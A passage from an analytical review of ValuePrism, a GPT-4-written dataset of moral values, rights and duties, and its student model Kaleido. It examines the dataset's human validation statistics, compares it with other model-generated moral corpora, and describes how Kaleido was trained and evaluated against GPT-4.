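To check the contents further, the team used Delphi to sort the situations into bad, okay and good. Even the actions that Delphi judged bad had considerations in their favour. The values, rights and duties that appeared mainly in support of bad actions include the duty to provide for family, the duty to save lives, the duty to follow orders and the right to a minimum standard of living. Situations about stealing bread may account for some of these.

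The datasheet gives the terms for ValuePrism's planned release in September 2023. The dataset is free on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models and data, but the team must approve each request for access. It is classed as a "medium-risk artifact" under the Allen Institute's ImpACT license, which allows research but not use in commercial products, real-world decisions or advice. The team did not plan any updates, so the lists contain only what one version of GPT-4 wrote in mid-2023.

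### Other moral corpora written by models

The moral text a model produces depends heavily on the prompt. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) uses a much narrower prompt than ValuePrism's. It gives the model a dilemma from a real post, two options, and the benefits and drawbacks of each, then asks for the "single most dominant core value" behind each option in one to four words. This yields two values per dilemma, while ValuePrism averages about seven considerations per action. The short answers are easier to count and compare, but they don't show whether the model passed over a second value or never considered one.

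In other projects, the model writes the situations too. For *Geometry of Values* (2026), researchers wrote 20 scenarios by hand, and GPT-4o turned each into 200 dilemmas for every pair of values, giving 4,000 dilemmas per pair. Each dilemma offers two actions, one serving each value. For *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), GPT-4.1 Mini wrote 690 requests for moral advice, three for every combination of 23 dilemmas and 10 kinds of relationship. Such grids guarantee even coverage of the categories the researchers thought of. ValuePrism's situations are less evenly distributed, but nobody had to think of the categories in advance.

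Context can change whether an action is acceptable, as when someone sets a fire at a barbecue rather than as revenge. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023), Rao, Jiang and colleagues, several of whom also worked on ValuePrism, took actions from Social Chemistry 101, a crowdsourced collection of rules of thumb. They had GPT-3 write two contexts that make each action more acceptable and two that make it less so, with a rationale for each. GPT-3 produced 212,000 contexts for 60,000 actions.

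In early human checks, only about half of GPT-3's contexts were valid. The team therefore trained a critic on about 20,000 contexts labelled by crowdworkers and used it to filter the 212,000 contexts down to 85,000. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 student model on the remaining contexts.

The student then generated ten contexts in each direction for new actions, and the critic discarded the bad ones. A second filter compared the remaining contexts in pairs and removed one of any two that implied each other. The team trained the student on what was left and repeated the cycle. The final corpus, δ-Rules-of-Thumb, has 578,000 contexts and as many rationales for 115,000 actions. GPT-3 can have generated at most 15% of it.

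Raters judged a sample of 1,000 and accepted 85.9% of the contexts and 98.5% of the rationales. The gap makes sense because a context has to push the judgment in the requested direction, while a rationale only has to explain a given context. Some of the student model's faulty contexts were trivial, such as "Staying up all night while in a relationship". Others pushed the judgment the wrong way. Asked for a context that makes offering people money less acceptable, the student supplied a recipient in financial trouble.

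Rao and colleagues also report that the final student scored 86% to GPT-4's 77%, but those scores came from the same critic that had selected the student's training data. The human ratings are better evidence. Raters accepted 71% of the student's top answers and 56% of GPT-3's.

For *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) gave GPT-4 actions from Social Chemistry 101 that the original annotators expected people to disagree about. GPT-4 wrote a three-sentence dilemma from each action, ending in a choice between two actions. For each choice, it then wrote an 80-word story about what might go wrong. Finally, it listed everyone affected in the stories, directly or indirectly, and the values at stake for each of them.

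In one dilemma, a friend has cooked a dish that you dislike. If you eat it, GPT-4 assigns self-sacrifice and respect for others' effort to you, and care to the friend. It also assigns professionalism and responsibility to a health care provider, because in its story the dish gives you food poisoning. A drawback of this method is that some of the values depend on events GPT-4 made up. ValuePrism doesn't record whose concern each value is.

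Chiu and colleagues produced more than 50,000 dilemmas. They dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, which left 301 values. They sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics and took 80 from each, keeping 1,360 in total. The cutoff makes the statistics steadier, but it also removes values that GPT-4 rarely raised, some of which may matter a great deal to a small group.

The researchers validated the corpus by comparing it with Reddit, rather than by asking raters to accept or reject each item. They took 30 posts from a forum for contested personal conflicts and used software to find the three most similar dilemmas for each. They judged half of these 90 dilemmas to be really similar. For five well-matched posts, they also checked whether GPT-4's values appeared in the readers' comments, and about 60% did. This check measures how many of GPT-4's values the commenters raised, but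 not how many of the commenters' values GPT-4 missed.

In *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025) gave their teacher models, GPT-4o and its smaller version, a fixed list of values from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of the concerns that cultures share. The models wrote a scenario and then a rule of conduct that each value implies in it. For example, when a doctor learns that a terminally ill patient wants to end their life, sanctity implies a rule to uphold the sanctity of life. The models then argued both that a given action follows the rule and that it breaks the rule, so that the corpus would contain plausible but wrong reasoning.

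People with graduate-level education or above scored the arguments. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 for the step from value to rule and 0.70 for the step from rule to verdict. Like Fleiss' kappa, alpha is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. An acceptance rate would mean little for the second step because the team wanted some arguments to fail.

**Conflicts that a solver can check.** De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a Google model, Gemma-4 31B, extract dilemmas from four novels, with *Les Misérables* supplying almost half. For each dilemma, Gemma also translated the circumstances (P) and the two competing duties (D₁ and D₂) into logical formulas. A solver, a program that searches for a way to make formulas true together, then tested three conditions:

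- P and D₁ can hold together.
- P and D₂ can hold together.
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold together.

In the case of bread theft, let P be "the children eat only if the father steals", D₁ be "the children eat" and D₂ be "the father does not steal". Either duty can hold on its own, but if both hold, the father must both steal and not steal, so the case passes. If a neighbour would give the family bread, P is false, both duties can hold, and the case fails.

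Of 185 dilemmas from the novels, 156 passed (84%). The team also tried dilemmas that a model invented without a literary source, and 101 of the first 130 passed (78%). In 20 of the 29 failures, the person facing the dilemma had a way out, and in seven of those the model had supplied no circumstances. The other nine had faulty formulas.

This test is strict and takes little compute, but the solver checks only the formulas. Gemma wrote both the summary of the story and the formulas, so a dilemma can pass because Gemma left out the neighbour. ValuePrism has no such test. Its closest equivalent is a list with some items marked "supports" and others marked "opposes", which shows that there are reasons on both sides but not that a person must give one of them up.

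| Corpus | Teacher model | What the model had to write | Size | Validation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ValuePrism | GPT-4 | Every value, right and duty bearing on an action | 218,300 considerations for 31,000 situations | All three crowdworkers accepted 91% of the items in a 10% sample |
| δ-Rules-of-Thumb | GPT-3, then its own student | Contexts that make an action more or less acceptable, with rationales | 578,000 contexts and 578,000 rationales | Raters accepted 85.9% of contexts and 98.5% of rationales in a sample of 1,000 |
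| DailyDilemmas | GPT-4 | A dilemma, its possible consequences and the values of everyone affected | 1,360 dilemmas with 301 values | Half of 90 dilemmas resembled a matching Reddit post |
| Dilemmas from novels | Gemma-4 31B | Two clashing duties, in words and in formulas | 156 dilemmas | A solver passed 84% of 185 candidates |

The corpora can't be ranked by the percentages in the last column. ValuePrism's 91% is the share of items that three people agreed were relevant and reasonable, which is a stricter standard than one person's approval. But the raters of δ-Rules-of-Thumb had a harder task, because they had to decide whether a context really shifts a moral judgment, and in which direction.

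The share of a corpus that people check also varies. In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, two people checked 100 of the 690 requests for advice. For *D2VBench* (2026), a benchmark of value dilemmas from daily life, two annotators marked every dilemma as qualified or unqualified, and experts settled disagreements. Checking everything would have been expensive for ValuePrism, since checking a tenth of the lists cost more than four times as much as generating all of them.

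## What the human checks measured

Sorensen and colleagues showed GPT-4's lists to people in two studies, and much of the difference between the results comes from what the team asked. In the quality study, crowdworkers called 97% of the considerations good and almost never thought of one that GPT-4 had missed. In the agreement study, a group with more varied backgrounds personally agreed with 81% of the considerations and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time.

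### The quality study

Three Mechanical Turk workers reviewed GPT-4's output for each of about 3,000 situations, a tenth of those in ValuePrism. For every value, right and duty GPT-4 had listed, they read its explanation and answered yes or no to two questions, whether the item was "good (relevant, sensible, and reasonable)" and whether GPT-4 had chosen the right valence label. In the speeding entry, for example, a worker had to say whether safety really opposes the drive.

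The instructions defined an item as relevant if someone might consider it when thinking about the action and it fits the definition of a value, right or duty. An item is sensible if its explanation is coherent. Workers judged whether it was reasonable by the question, "Even if you disagree with the explanation, could someone else find it reasonable?" A worker who thinks a medical emergency excuses any speed could therefore still accept the duty to obey the law as reasonable. The team wanted judgments of relevance, not moral opinions, and expected people to differ less on relevance.

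The instructions also said that it was okay to see no bad examples, since this could happen by chance. This may have kept conscientious workers from inventing faults, but it also told them that approving everything was a normal result.

All three workers accepted 91% of the items and 87% of the valence labels. The study cost $4,680, or 52 cents per reading of a list. Workers earned at least $15 an hour on average, so each reading took at most about two minutes. In that time, a worker read about seven considerations with their explanations and answered about 14 questions, which leaves under ten seconds per question.

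### Why kappa was only .04

The same judgments gave a Fleiss' kappa of .04 for quality and .12 for valence, both close to chance. The kappa of .04 and the headline figure of 91% come from the same pattern of votes, so they don't contradict each other.

For every 1,000 items, workers made 3,000 judgments. They answered "good" 97% of the time, so about 90 judgments were rejections. All three workers accepted 910 of the items, so about 90 items received at least one rejection. Therefore, when one worker rejected an item, the other two nearly always accepted it.

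Workers who rejected items at random would produce the same pattern. If each of three workers independently accepts 97% of items, the chance that all three accept a given item is 0.97³, or about 91.3%. The table compares this with a case in which 3% of the items are plainly bad and every worker rejects them.

| Out of 1,000 items | Each worker rejects 3% at random | All workers reject the same 3% | Quality study |
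| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted by all three | 913 | 970 | 910 |
| Rejected by at least one | 87 | 30 | 90 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0 | 1 | .04 |

Kappa measures how far the annotators got from the random case towards the perfect one:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer about an item. Pₑ is the share that would match by chance, given how often people say "good" overall. With 97% "good" answers, two people match by chance if both say "good" or both say "bad":

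Pₑ = 0.97² + 0.03² = 0.942

Chance alone produces 94.2% agreement, which leaves 5.8 percentage points to gain. A kappa of .04 means that the workers gained 4% of that, or about 0.2 points, and agreed on about 94.4% of pairs. With so little room, rounding affects the result, and the rounded figures of 91% and 97% give a kappa slightly below zero.

Sorensen and colleagues reply that low kappas are a known effect of highly skewed data, and that absolute agreement of 91% and 87% is high. They cite Randolph (2005), whose version of kappa assumes that a person answering by chance picks each option equally often. On that assumption, chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is 50%, and the same votes give a kappa of about .89. But a careless worker in this study is unlikely to have answered "no" half the time. Answering "yes" to everything is easier, especially when the instructions say it is okay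 to find nothing wrong.

The team's later data support their point that kappa depends on the mix of items. When they compared Kaleido with GPT-4, three workers judged the valence labels from six systems, some weak. Pairs agreed 86% of the time, less than the roughly 92% implied by the quality study, yet kappa rose from .12 to .345. More of the labels were wrong, and workers often agreed on which ones. In the same evaluation, kappa for relevance was only .073, although pairs agreed 90% of the time.

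The low kappa therefore shows that the rejections carry almost no information about which items are bad, but it does not show that GPT-4's lists are bad. Perhaps nearly everything on the lists was acceptable and the rejections were slips or personal quirks. Or perhaps workers approved most items without much thought, including bad ones. Either would produce the 97% and 91% figures and a kappa near zero.

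The team could have tested whether workers would reject bad entries by hiding a few hundred errors among the real lists. It already had suitable errors, because Kaleido's training data pairs situations with considerations taken from other situations, such as punctuality for someone who cooks a dinner that nobody else likes. If workers had rejected most of these pairs, their approval of the real entries would be much stronger evidence of quality. The team does not report such a check.

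### What acceptance establishes

Even on the favourable reading, 91% measures precision by a generous standard, since an item passes if somebody else could find it reasonable. It is good evidence that GPT-4 rarely wrote nonsense or irrelevant considerations, but we can learn little from it about how many people hold a value or how much weight they give it.

The 91% figure also applies to individual items rather than whole lists. If the rejections are spread evenly, a list of seven items has about a 52% chance (0.91 to the seventh power) that all three workers accept everything on it. Most of the rejected items are probably fine, given how isolated the rejections were, but keeping only fully approved lists would mean discarding about half the dataset.

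Sorensen and colleagues write that the dataset surpasses the typical quality of human-written data. They cite earlier corpora, including the human-written commonsense triples in West and colleagues' comparison, 86.8% of which workers accepted. Those workers judged whether an inference about everyday life was true at least sometimes. Whether somebody could reasonably hold a value is a different question, and workers would probably say yes to it more readily. A direct comparison would have needed human-written lists for the same situations, judged by the same workers.

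### Finding what is missing

The quality study also tried to measure coverage, the share of the considerations people would raise that appear in a list. Workers could tick a box for a missing value, right or duty and describe it in a few words. They made suggestions 0.35% of the time, which is about 32 suggestions if the base is the roughly 9,000 readings. Sorensen and colleagues take this to mean that people find it hard to think of considerations that GPT-4 missed.

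Difficulty is one explanation for the blank checkboxes, but the form also made leaving them blank the easiest choice. Workers had to answer yes or no for every listed item, but they could skip the three checkboxes. Ticking one meant thinking of a new consideration and writing it down, and the pay was 52 cents either way.

Checking a listed item is also a different task from noticing a missing one. A worker can judge "Right to safety" by comparing it with the situation, but has to think of calling an ambulance to notice that nobody has mentioned it. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem in legal documents drafted by AI. A reviewer can look up a fabricated citation, but nothing in the text points to a controlling case that the draft left out, so the reviewer has to redo the work to find it. The paper contrasts this with software that searches a fixed set of documents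 for relevant ones, where recall has a clear denominator, the number of relevant documents in the set.

Medical notes can be used to test how well reviewers find omissions, because a transcript records what the doctor and patient said. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error, and had language models rate them. A score of 0.5 means that a model is no better than chance at rating the flawed copy lower. Across eight designs, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered fact, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Rewording the request and taking several votes did not make the models usable for detecting omissions.

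Changing the task helped. The model first listed the facts that the transcript establishes, then checked the note for each one. A version that did this in a single step caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of clean ones. A slower version with separate steps caught 24.6%, with 2.7% false alarms. Both still missed most omissions, but asking whether a particular fact is in the note gives a reviewer something to look for, unlike asking whether anything is missing.

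People may not share machine reviewers' tendency to miss omissions more often than errors. Fox and colleagues suspect that it is peculiar to machines, and cite a study with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. But a physician who reviews a note knows what it should cover and can check it against the consultation. ValuePrism's workers had only a seven-word situation and GPT-4's list. To have something to check the list against, they could have written down their own considerations before seeing it, then checked which ones GPT-4 had included.

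One person's list would not be a complete answer key either. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for public datasets and found that every one differed materially from its transcript, most often because facts were missing. Any measure of coverage would therefore have to pool the considerations of many people.

### The agreement study

To learn whose values the lists represent, the team recruited annotators for the agreement study through CloudResearch, a service that can target participants by demographic group. They report 613 annotators in the main text and 612 in the appendix, all based in the United States. The annotators made 31,000 judgments about 683 values, rights and duties in 100 situations, for $3,562.95.

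For each item, the main question was now "Do you personally agree with this value claim, as related to the action?" In one example, the action was copying the design of a brushless drivetrain without credit, and the first claim was that this undermines the value of creativity. After judging the claims, annotators saw the whole list again on a separate screen and said whether they had any opinions or perspectives that it left out.

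People agreed with the claims 81% of the time on average. The spread between claims is wide:

- Everyone agreed that encouraging people to prevent theft can promote personal responsibility.
- About 82% agreed that giving food and shelter to a fugitive in 1851 Pennsylvania shows compassion.
- Only 24% agreed that killing a potato to save a frog might show a lack of respect for nature.
- Only 8% agreed that tenants might have a duty of gratitude to tip their landlord.

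The two standards can give opposite results for the same claim. Hardly anyone agrees with the tipping claim, but a worker in the quality study could have accepted it because somebody might. Rejection by most people isn't necessarily a fault in a dataset meant to cover many viewpoints. If anything, the average agreement of 81% is more concerning, because it could mean that GPT-4 tended to leave out contested values. Sorensen and colleagues instead infer that most of ValuePrism consists of widely shared values.

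GPT-4's hedged style also makes agreement easier. For example, on hacking a company to tell it about its flaws, everyone agreed with the claim that revealing flaws might promote openness but that the information could be dangerous in the wrong hands. People can agree with that claim whether they approve of the hack or object to it.

### From 0.35% to 30%

The rate of missing perspectives was 30%, more than 80 times the rate of suggestions in the quality study. Sorensen and colleagues were not surprised, because someone may find a list reasonable without agreeing with it, and they consider personal agreement much more subjective.

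The two requests also differed in form. In the quality study, workers could use an optional checkbox to report a missing value, right or duty. In the agreement study, every annotator saw a separate screen with a direct question about opinions or perspectives of any kind. Someone who thought "it depends how ill she is" could have said so in the agreement study, but would have struggled to express it as a missing value, right or duty in the quality study.

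The team read the free-text responses and counted each one as a missing perspective unless it was blank or said something like "I agree with it all". They found that many of the responses they counted were of little use. Some people wrote only "Yes". Others gave verdicts or general advice, such as "do what is correct" or "Take care of orphan is not wrong". Sorensen and colleagues see a weakness of their framework in these answers, since some moral perspectives don't fit neatly into values, rights and duties.

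The 30% figure therefore overestimates how often considerations were missing, but nobody has measured by how much. Even if only one in ten coded answers named a real consideration, the rate would be 3%, still several times the rate in the quality study.

The demographic mix of the annotators probably explains little of the gap. White annotators reported a missing perspective 30.8% of the time, Black annotators 32.1% and straight annotators 29.1%, so the rate was high in the largest groups too.

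### Testing for differences between groups

Sorensen and colleagues tested for differences in agreement and in missing perspectives across eight characteristics: age, gender, race, political orientation, sexual orientation, religion, religiosity and education. They found no significant differences after correcting for the number of tests.

The first method was analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than expected from the variation within the groups. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the groups do not really differ. The 16 p-values ranged from .132 to .995, all above the usual significance threshold of .05.

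The second method compared the largest group with everyone else or, for ordered categories such as age, tested for a trend. Two of these 16 tests had p-values below .05. Men were more likely than other people to report that perspectives were missing (p = .021), and straight people were less likely than others to do so (p = .029).

In 32 tests, chance alone would produce an average of 1.6 p-values below .05 (32 × 0.05), and the chance of at least one is about 81% if the tests are independent. The team therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. The new threshold is 0.05 / 32, or about .0016, and neither of the two low p-values comes close. The correction is sound, and two low values are about what chance would produce.

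A test that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists, particularly when few people are tested. The study included 35 bisexual annotators, 34 Hispanic, eight Native American, seven Jewish, seven Buddhist, five non-binary, three Hindu, two Muslim and two Middle Eastern. The two Muslim annotators agreed with 90% of the claims, with a standard error (the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value) of 30 points. Two people are too few to support conclusions about Muslims in the United States or elsewhere. The demographic tables also leave out about a quarter or more of the annotators, since they cover only 468 people, and only 412 for race.

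The test comparing straight annotators with everyone else combines smaller groups, which can hide differences between them. Bisexual annotators reported missing perspectives 56.5% of the time, nearly twice the rate for straight annotators, while the ten lesbian annotators did so 15.9% of the time. The figure for bisexual annotators might be a fluke, since a table of some 50 subgroups could contain such an outlier by chance, but a follow-up study could check it cheaply.

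Another problem, which a bigger sample would not fix, is that the tests compare average agreement over all claims. Two groups can have the same average while agreeing with different claims. Sorensen and colleagues list the six claims that most divided liberals from conservatives.

| Action and claim | Liberals who agreed | Conservatives who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping a fugitive in 1851 Pennsylvania: duty to protect life | 16 of 17 | 7 of 17 |
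| Selling weapons to Saudi Arabia: right to life | 19 of 19 | 9 of 14 |
| Redistributing rich people's land to the poor: efficiency | 11 of 14 | 0 of 3 |
| Giving people things for free: personal responsibility | 4 of 16 | 8 of 9 |
| Hugging someone: social norms | 13 of 22 | 13 of 13 |
| Scolding your saintly father at a wedding: emotional expression | 23 of 29 | 6 of 6 |
| All six together | 86 of 117 (74%) | 43 of 62 (69%) |

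The groups differ by at least 20 points on every claim but by only about four on the total. An analysis of averages would miss the disagreements between groups that a dataset of plural values most needs to capture.

The table does not prove that the divisions are real. The team picked these six from 683 claims because their gaps were so large, and a search like that will turn up some large gaps by chance. The fugitive claim has the strongest evidence, but a gap that large would arise by chance in roughly one of every 400 claims, so one or two among 683 would be unsurprising. Still, several of the splits run in the direction that American politics would predict, which chance alone would not explain. Settling the question would require many more people per claim and a test of whether political orientation predicts which claims a person accepts.

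### How readily people accept a model's suggestions

Everyone in both studies judged the situations with GPT-4's answer already on the screen. Recent experiments suggest that seeing an answer like this is enough to change people's judgments, most of all when no answer is clearly right.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main part used 200 quotes from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Five people labelled each quote with themes from a list of 20, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Some worked unaided, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels, either as text or already highlighted on the page, and could accept or ignore them.

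A majority of annotators chose only 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested when they worked without seeing the suggestions, and 81% to 87%, depending on the format, when they saw them. The share on which all five annotators agreed rose from 8% to 38% when the page highlighted the labels in advance. Annotators were no faster with suggestions but felt more confident. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as before, so they had not stopped reading.

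The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. Unaided annotators found "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 quotes, which made it the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found it in 19. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was .47 when graded against the unaided labels and .79 against the labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions.

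Schroeder and colleagues point out that high agreement among people who have seen the suggestions indicates reliable labels only if GPT-4 reads the themes more correctly than people do on their own, and this is hard to show for subjective questions. They also note that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence and that experts might resist more.

Reviewers miss many errors even when there is a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted the errors. People caught 82% of the errors in which digits were wrong, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for what counts as an emission. Deciding whether a duty applies to a situation is closer to the second kind of check.

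Beck and colleagues also found that people flagged fewer errors when they had to supply the correct value for each one. The effect was small, and overall accuracy hardly changed, because people also flagged fewer correct figures by mistake. ValuePrism's optional checkboxes may have discouraged reporting in the same way, since reporting a gap took extra work. A bonus for the most accurate annotators made no difference. The best predictor of accuracy was a person's attitude to AI, with sceptics catching more errors. ValuePrism's agreement study did not include attitude to AI among its eight characteristics.

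Moral judgments seem to change too. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants completely reversed their judgment of a moral dilemma after reading counterarguments from a language model. The experiment had no group that read human counterarguments, so it can't show whether the model was more persuasive than a person would have been.

Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, compared the influence of a human majority with that of an AI. Their 165 participants in Russia answered 18 dilemmas related to the trolley problem. Some joined a video call with six actors and answered after hearing four of them give the same unpopular answer. Others heard a synthetic voice that they took for an AI, which gave an answer either alone or with one or two sentences of justification. The researchers report that the AI with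 reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, and that the bare answers had less effect. This result needs some caution, because they describe their index of conformity as a distance from the control group's answers. Taken literally, that means a low score shows resistance to the pressure, but they read it as conformity.

If reasons do add to the influence on raters, ValuePrism is a strong case, because every consideration came with at least a sentence of justification. The effect would probably be larger in the agreement study, where people gave their own opinions, than in the quality study, where they judged whether an explanation made sense.

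Agreement statistics can't reveal this kind of influence. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators can overstate quality when all of them have seen the same suggestion. In the quality study, a shared push towards "yes" would raise both the 97% and the 91%, and kappa would stay near zero because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance when most answers are "yes". Measuring the push requires people who have not seen the suggestions, like the unaided annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Neither ValuePrism study had such a group.

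## Training the student and comparing it with its teacher

Sorensen and colleagues split GPT-4's lists of values, rights and duties into short training examples and fine-tuned an open model on them to create Kaleido. Crowdworkers had read only a tenth of the lists, so people had not checked most of the training data. The researchers then paid crowdworkers to compare Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's. By a modest margin, the workers preferred the lists from the larger versions of Kaleido, which were also longer.

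### Four tasks from one entry

Kaleido can name a consideration for a situation (generation), judge whether a given consideration bears on it (relevance), label the consideration as supporting, opposing or either (valence), and explain the connection (explanation). A tag at the start of each input marks the task. The speeding entry becomes examples like these:

| Task | Input | Correct output |
| --- | --- | --- |
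| Generation | The situation | Value: Safety |
| Relevance | The situation and "Value: Safety" | Yes |
| Relevance | The situation and "Value: Cleanliness" | No |
| Valence | The situation and "Value: Safety" | Opposes |
| Explanation | The situation and "Value: Safety" | High speed raises the risk of an accident for everyone on the road |

Cleanliness is an invented example here. It stands for a consideration that the team borrowed from some other situation's list.

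The eight considerations in the speeding entry yield 40 examples, with eight each for generation, valence and explanation, and 16 for relevance. The whole dataset yields about 1.1 million, of which 437,000 are for relevance and about 219,000 for each of the other tasks. The team kept 10% of the situations for tuning and 10% for testing, which left 874,000 examples for training.

The generation input contains only the situation, so the speeding case appears eight times, each with a different correct answer. Training pushes Kaleido to divide its probability among these answers, and the team later uses this to get many different considerations from the model.

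Unlike GPT-4, Kaleido generates the explanation and the label in separate runs. Neither run includes the other's result, so the explanation and label can contradict each other. For "someone cuts me off. i honk ten times", Kaleido generated an explanation that honking may show respect for others by expressing concern for their well-being, but it labelled respect for others as opposing the honking.

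### What the relevance score measures

GPT-4 listed only considerations that it treated as relevant, so a model trained on those lists alone could answer "yes" whenever it was asked if a consideration was relevant. The team created negative examples by contrastive sampling, pairing each situation with considerations from other situations' lists. Judging by the totals, there is one negative example for every real entry.

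The team reports no check that the borrowed items were actually irrelevant. For example, GPT-4 left the duty to seek alternative solutions off its list for the speeding case, so a random draw could pair the two and label the duty irrelevant. Training on such pairs can teach the student to repeat GPT-4's omissions.

This way of building the data also determines what the relevance score means. The score is the probability that Kaleido gives to "relevant" as opposed to "irrelevant". If the negatives come at random from all the lists, a model that fits the training data perfectly will give consideration v in situation a the score

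R(v|a) = p / (p + q)

where p is the chance that GPT-4 lists v for a, and q is the chance that the random draw adds v to a as a negative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-4 would list safety for the speeding case 80% of the time, and that the random draw would supply it 20% of the time because safety is so common in the dataset. Its score is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 0.80. Suppose GPT-4 would list the right to access healthcare only 50% of the time, but the random draw would supply it just 1% of the time. Its score is 0.5 / 0.51, or 0.98. The rarer item scores higher, and how much either one matters doesn't enter into the calculation.

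The *Model Card for Kaleido* from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) warns users that the score is not a measure of importance and is closer to the likelihood that GPT-4 would have generated the item for that situation.

### Training and accuracy

The team built Kaleido on Flan-T5, the open model it had also used to filter the Delphi queries. It trained Kaleido in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, with 3 billion as the default. Training the default version took 19 hours on two graphics processors. In most runs, the model began to overfit, or memorize its examples, after about two passes through the data.

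The accuracy figures in the table measure agreement with the dataset on held-out situations. The next two columns give crowdworkers' judgments of about 700 considerations from 100 test situations. Three workers judged each item from each system.

| Version | Relevance accuracy | Valence accuracy | Valence labels people accepted | Explanations people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaleido 60M | 66.0% | 59.7% | 72.3% | 75.9% |
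| Kaleido 220M | 83.5% | 74.5% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| Kaleido 770M | 87.2% | 79.2% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Kaleido 3B | 88.4% | 80.8% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Kaleido 11B | 89.1% | 81.9% | 92.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 93.1% | 94.7% |

Guessing would score 50% on relevance, since half the examples are negatives. Nearly all the gain from size comes below 770 million parameters, and the team chose 3 billion as a good compromise between quality and the amount of computation needed. Training on all four tasks together improved the valence score but made almost no difference to relevance. A 3-billion-parameter model trained only on valence scored 77.2% on that task.

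The 3B version of Kaleido disagreed with GPT-4's valence label about 19% of the time, yet people rejected its labels only slightly more often than GPT-4's (8.0% versus 6.9%). Even if every rejection fell on an item where the two models differed, that would account for only about 15 of the 19 points, so people must sometimes have accepted both answers. This estimate is rough because the human study used a smaller sample than the accuracy test. The likely reason is the "either" label, which is defensible for many considerations that could also be marked as supporting or opposing. Many of Kaleido's "errors" on the test set are therefore probably labels that people would accept.

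In this study, Kaleido labeled and explained considerations that GPT-4 had already chosen. The results are good evidence that its larger versions do this about as well as GPT-4, but the study didn't test their ability to choose considerations, which is a separate skill.

An outside comparison had more mixed results. In *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested models on 200 statements from psychological questionnaires, covering 50 values that do not appear in ValuePrism. Kaleido scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of its teacher, on relevance (83.5% to 79.8%) but lower on valence (82.5% to 87.5%). Answering "supports" every time would have scored 73% on valence, because 146 of the 200 statements support their value. A newer student with 8 billion parameters scored 90.0% on relevance and 91.5% on valence. Ye and colleagues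 trained it on ValuePrism and on other items from the collection of questionnaires that supplied the test, which probably gave it an advantage.

### From single answers to a list

To get a full list of considerations for a situation, the team has Kaleido generate far too many and then removes most of them.

1. Kaleido generates 100 candidates by beam search. At each step the program keeps the 100 most probable partial answers, extends each one, and again keeps the best 100.
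2. Kaleido gives every candidate a relevance score, and the program sorts them from highest to lowest.
3. The program goes down the sorted list and drops any candidate whose score is below a threshold. Values, rights and duties each have their own threshold.
4. It also drops a candidate that is too similar to one it has already kept.
5. Kaleido labels and explains the candidates that remain.

The program tests similarity by counting shared words and by using a separate model to turn each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. The second test can detect that "Duty to be honest" and "Duty to tell the truth" are similar, even though they share only the words "duty to".

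The program compares each candidate only with others of the same type, so one concern can appear under more than one type. For "Driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido listed safety as both a value and a right. Some repeats within a type also remain, such as rule-following and law-abiding behavior, which both appear among the values in the same list.

The team also used GPT-4 to set the thresholds, choosing those that made Kaleido's lists overlap most with GPT-4's on the tuning situations. They measured overlap with ROUGE, which scores how many words two texts share and in what order. A sensible consideration that GPT-4 left out lowers the score just as a silly one does. ROUGE also doesn't distinguish good lists from bad ones very well. On the test situations, the 3B version scored 0.51 out of 1 and the 60M version 0.45, although crowdworkers thought the 60M version's lists were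 much worse.

Users can change the thresholds to get longer or shorter lists. GPT-4 offers no such control, except through the wording of the request.

### Kaleido's lists against GPT-4's

For the main comparison, the team showed crowdworkers GPT-4's list next to another system's list for each of 200 test situations. For each pair, two workers judged which list was more correct (fewer mistakes or a higher share of relevant items), which was more complete, and which they preferred overall. The team told them to follow their gut on the last question and to avoid calling the lists equal if they could.

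Workers saw the names of the considerations but not their explanations or valence labels, so the contradictory answer about honking could not have counted against Kaleido in this comparison.

The figures below are win rates against GPT-4, so 50% means a draw.

| System | Overall | Coverage | Accuracy | Items per list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaleido 11B | 58.3% | 71.1% | 62.5% | 8.3 |
| Kaleido 3B | 55.5% | 65.1% | 58.9% | 8.2 |
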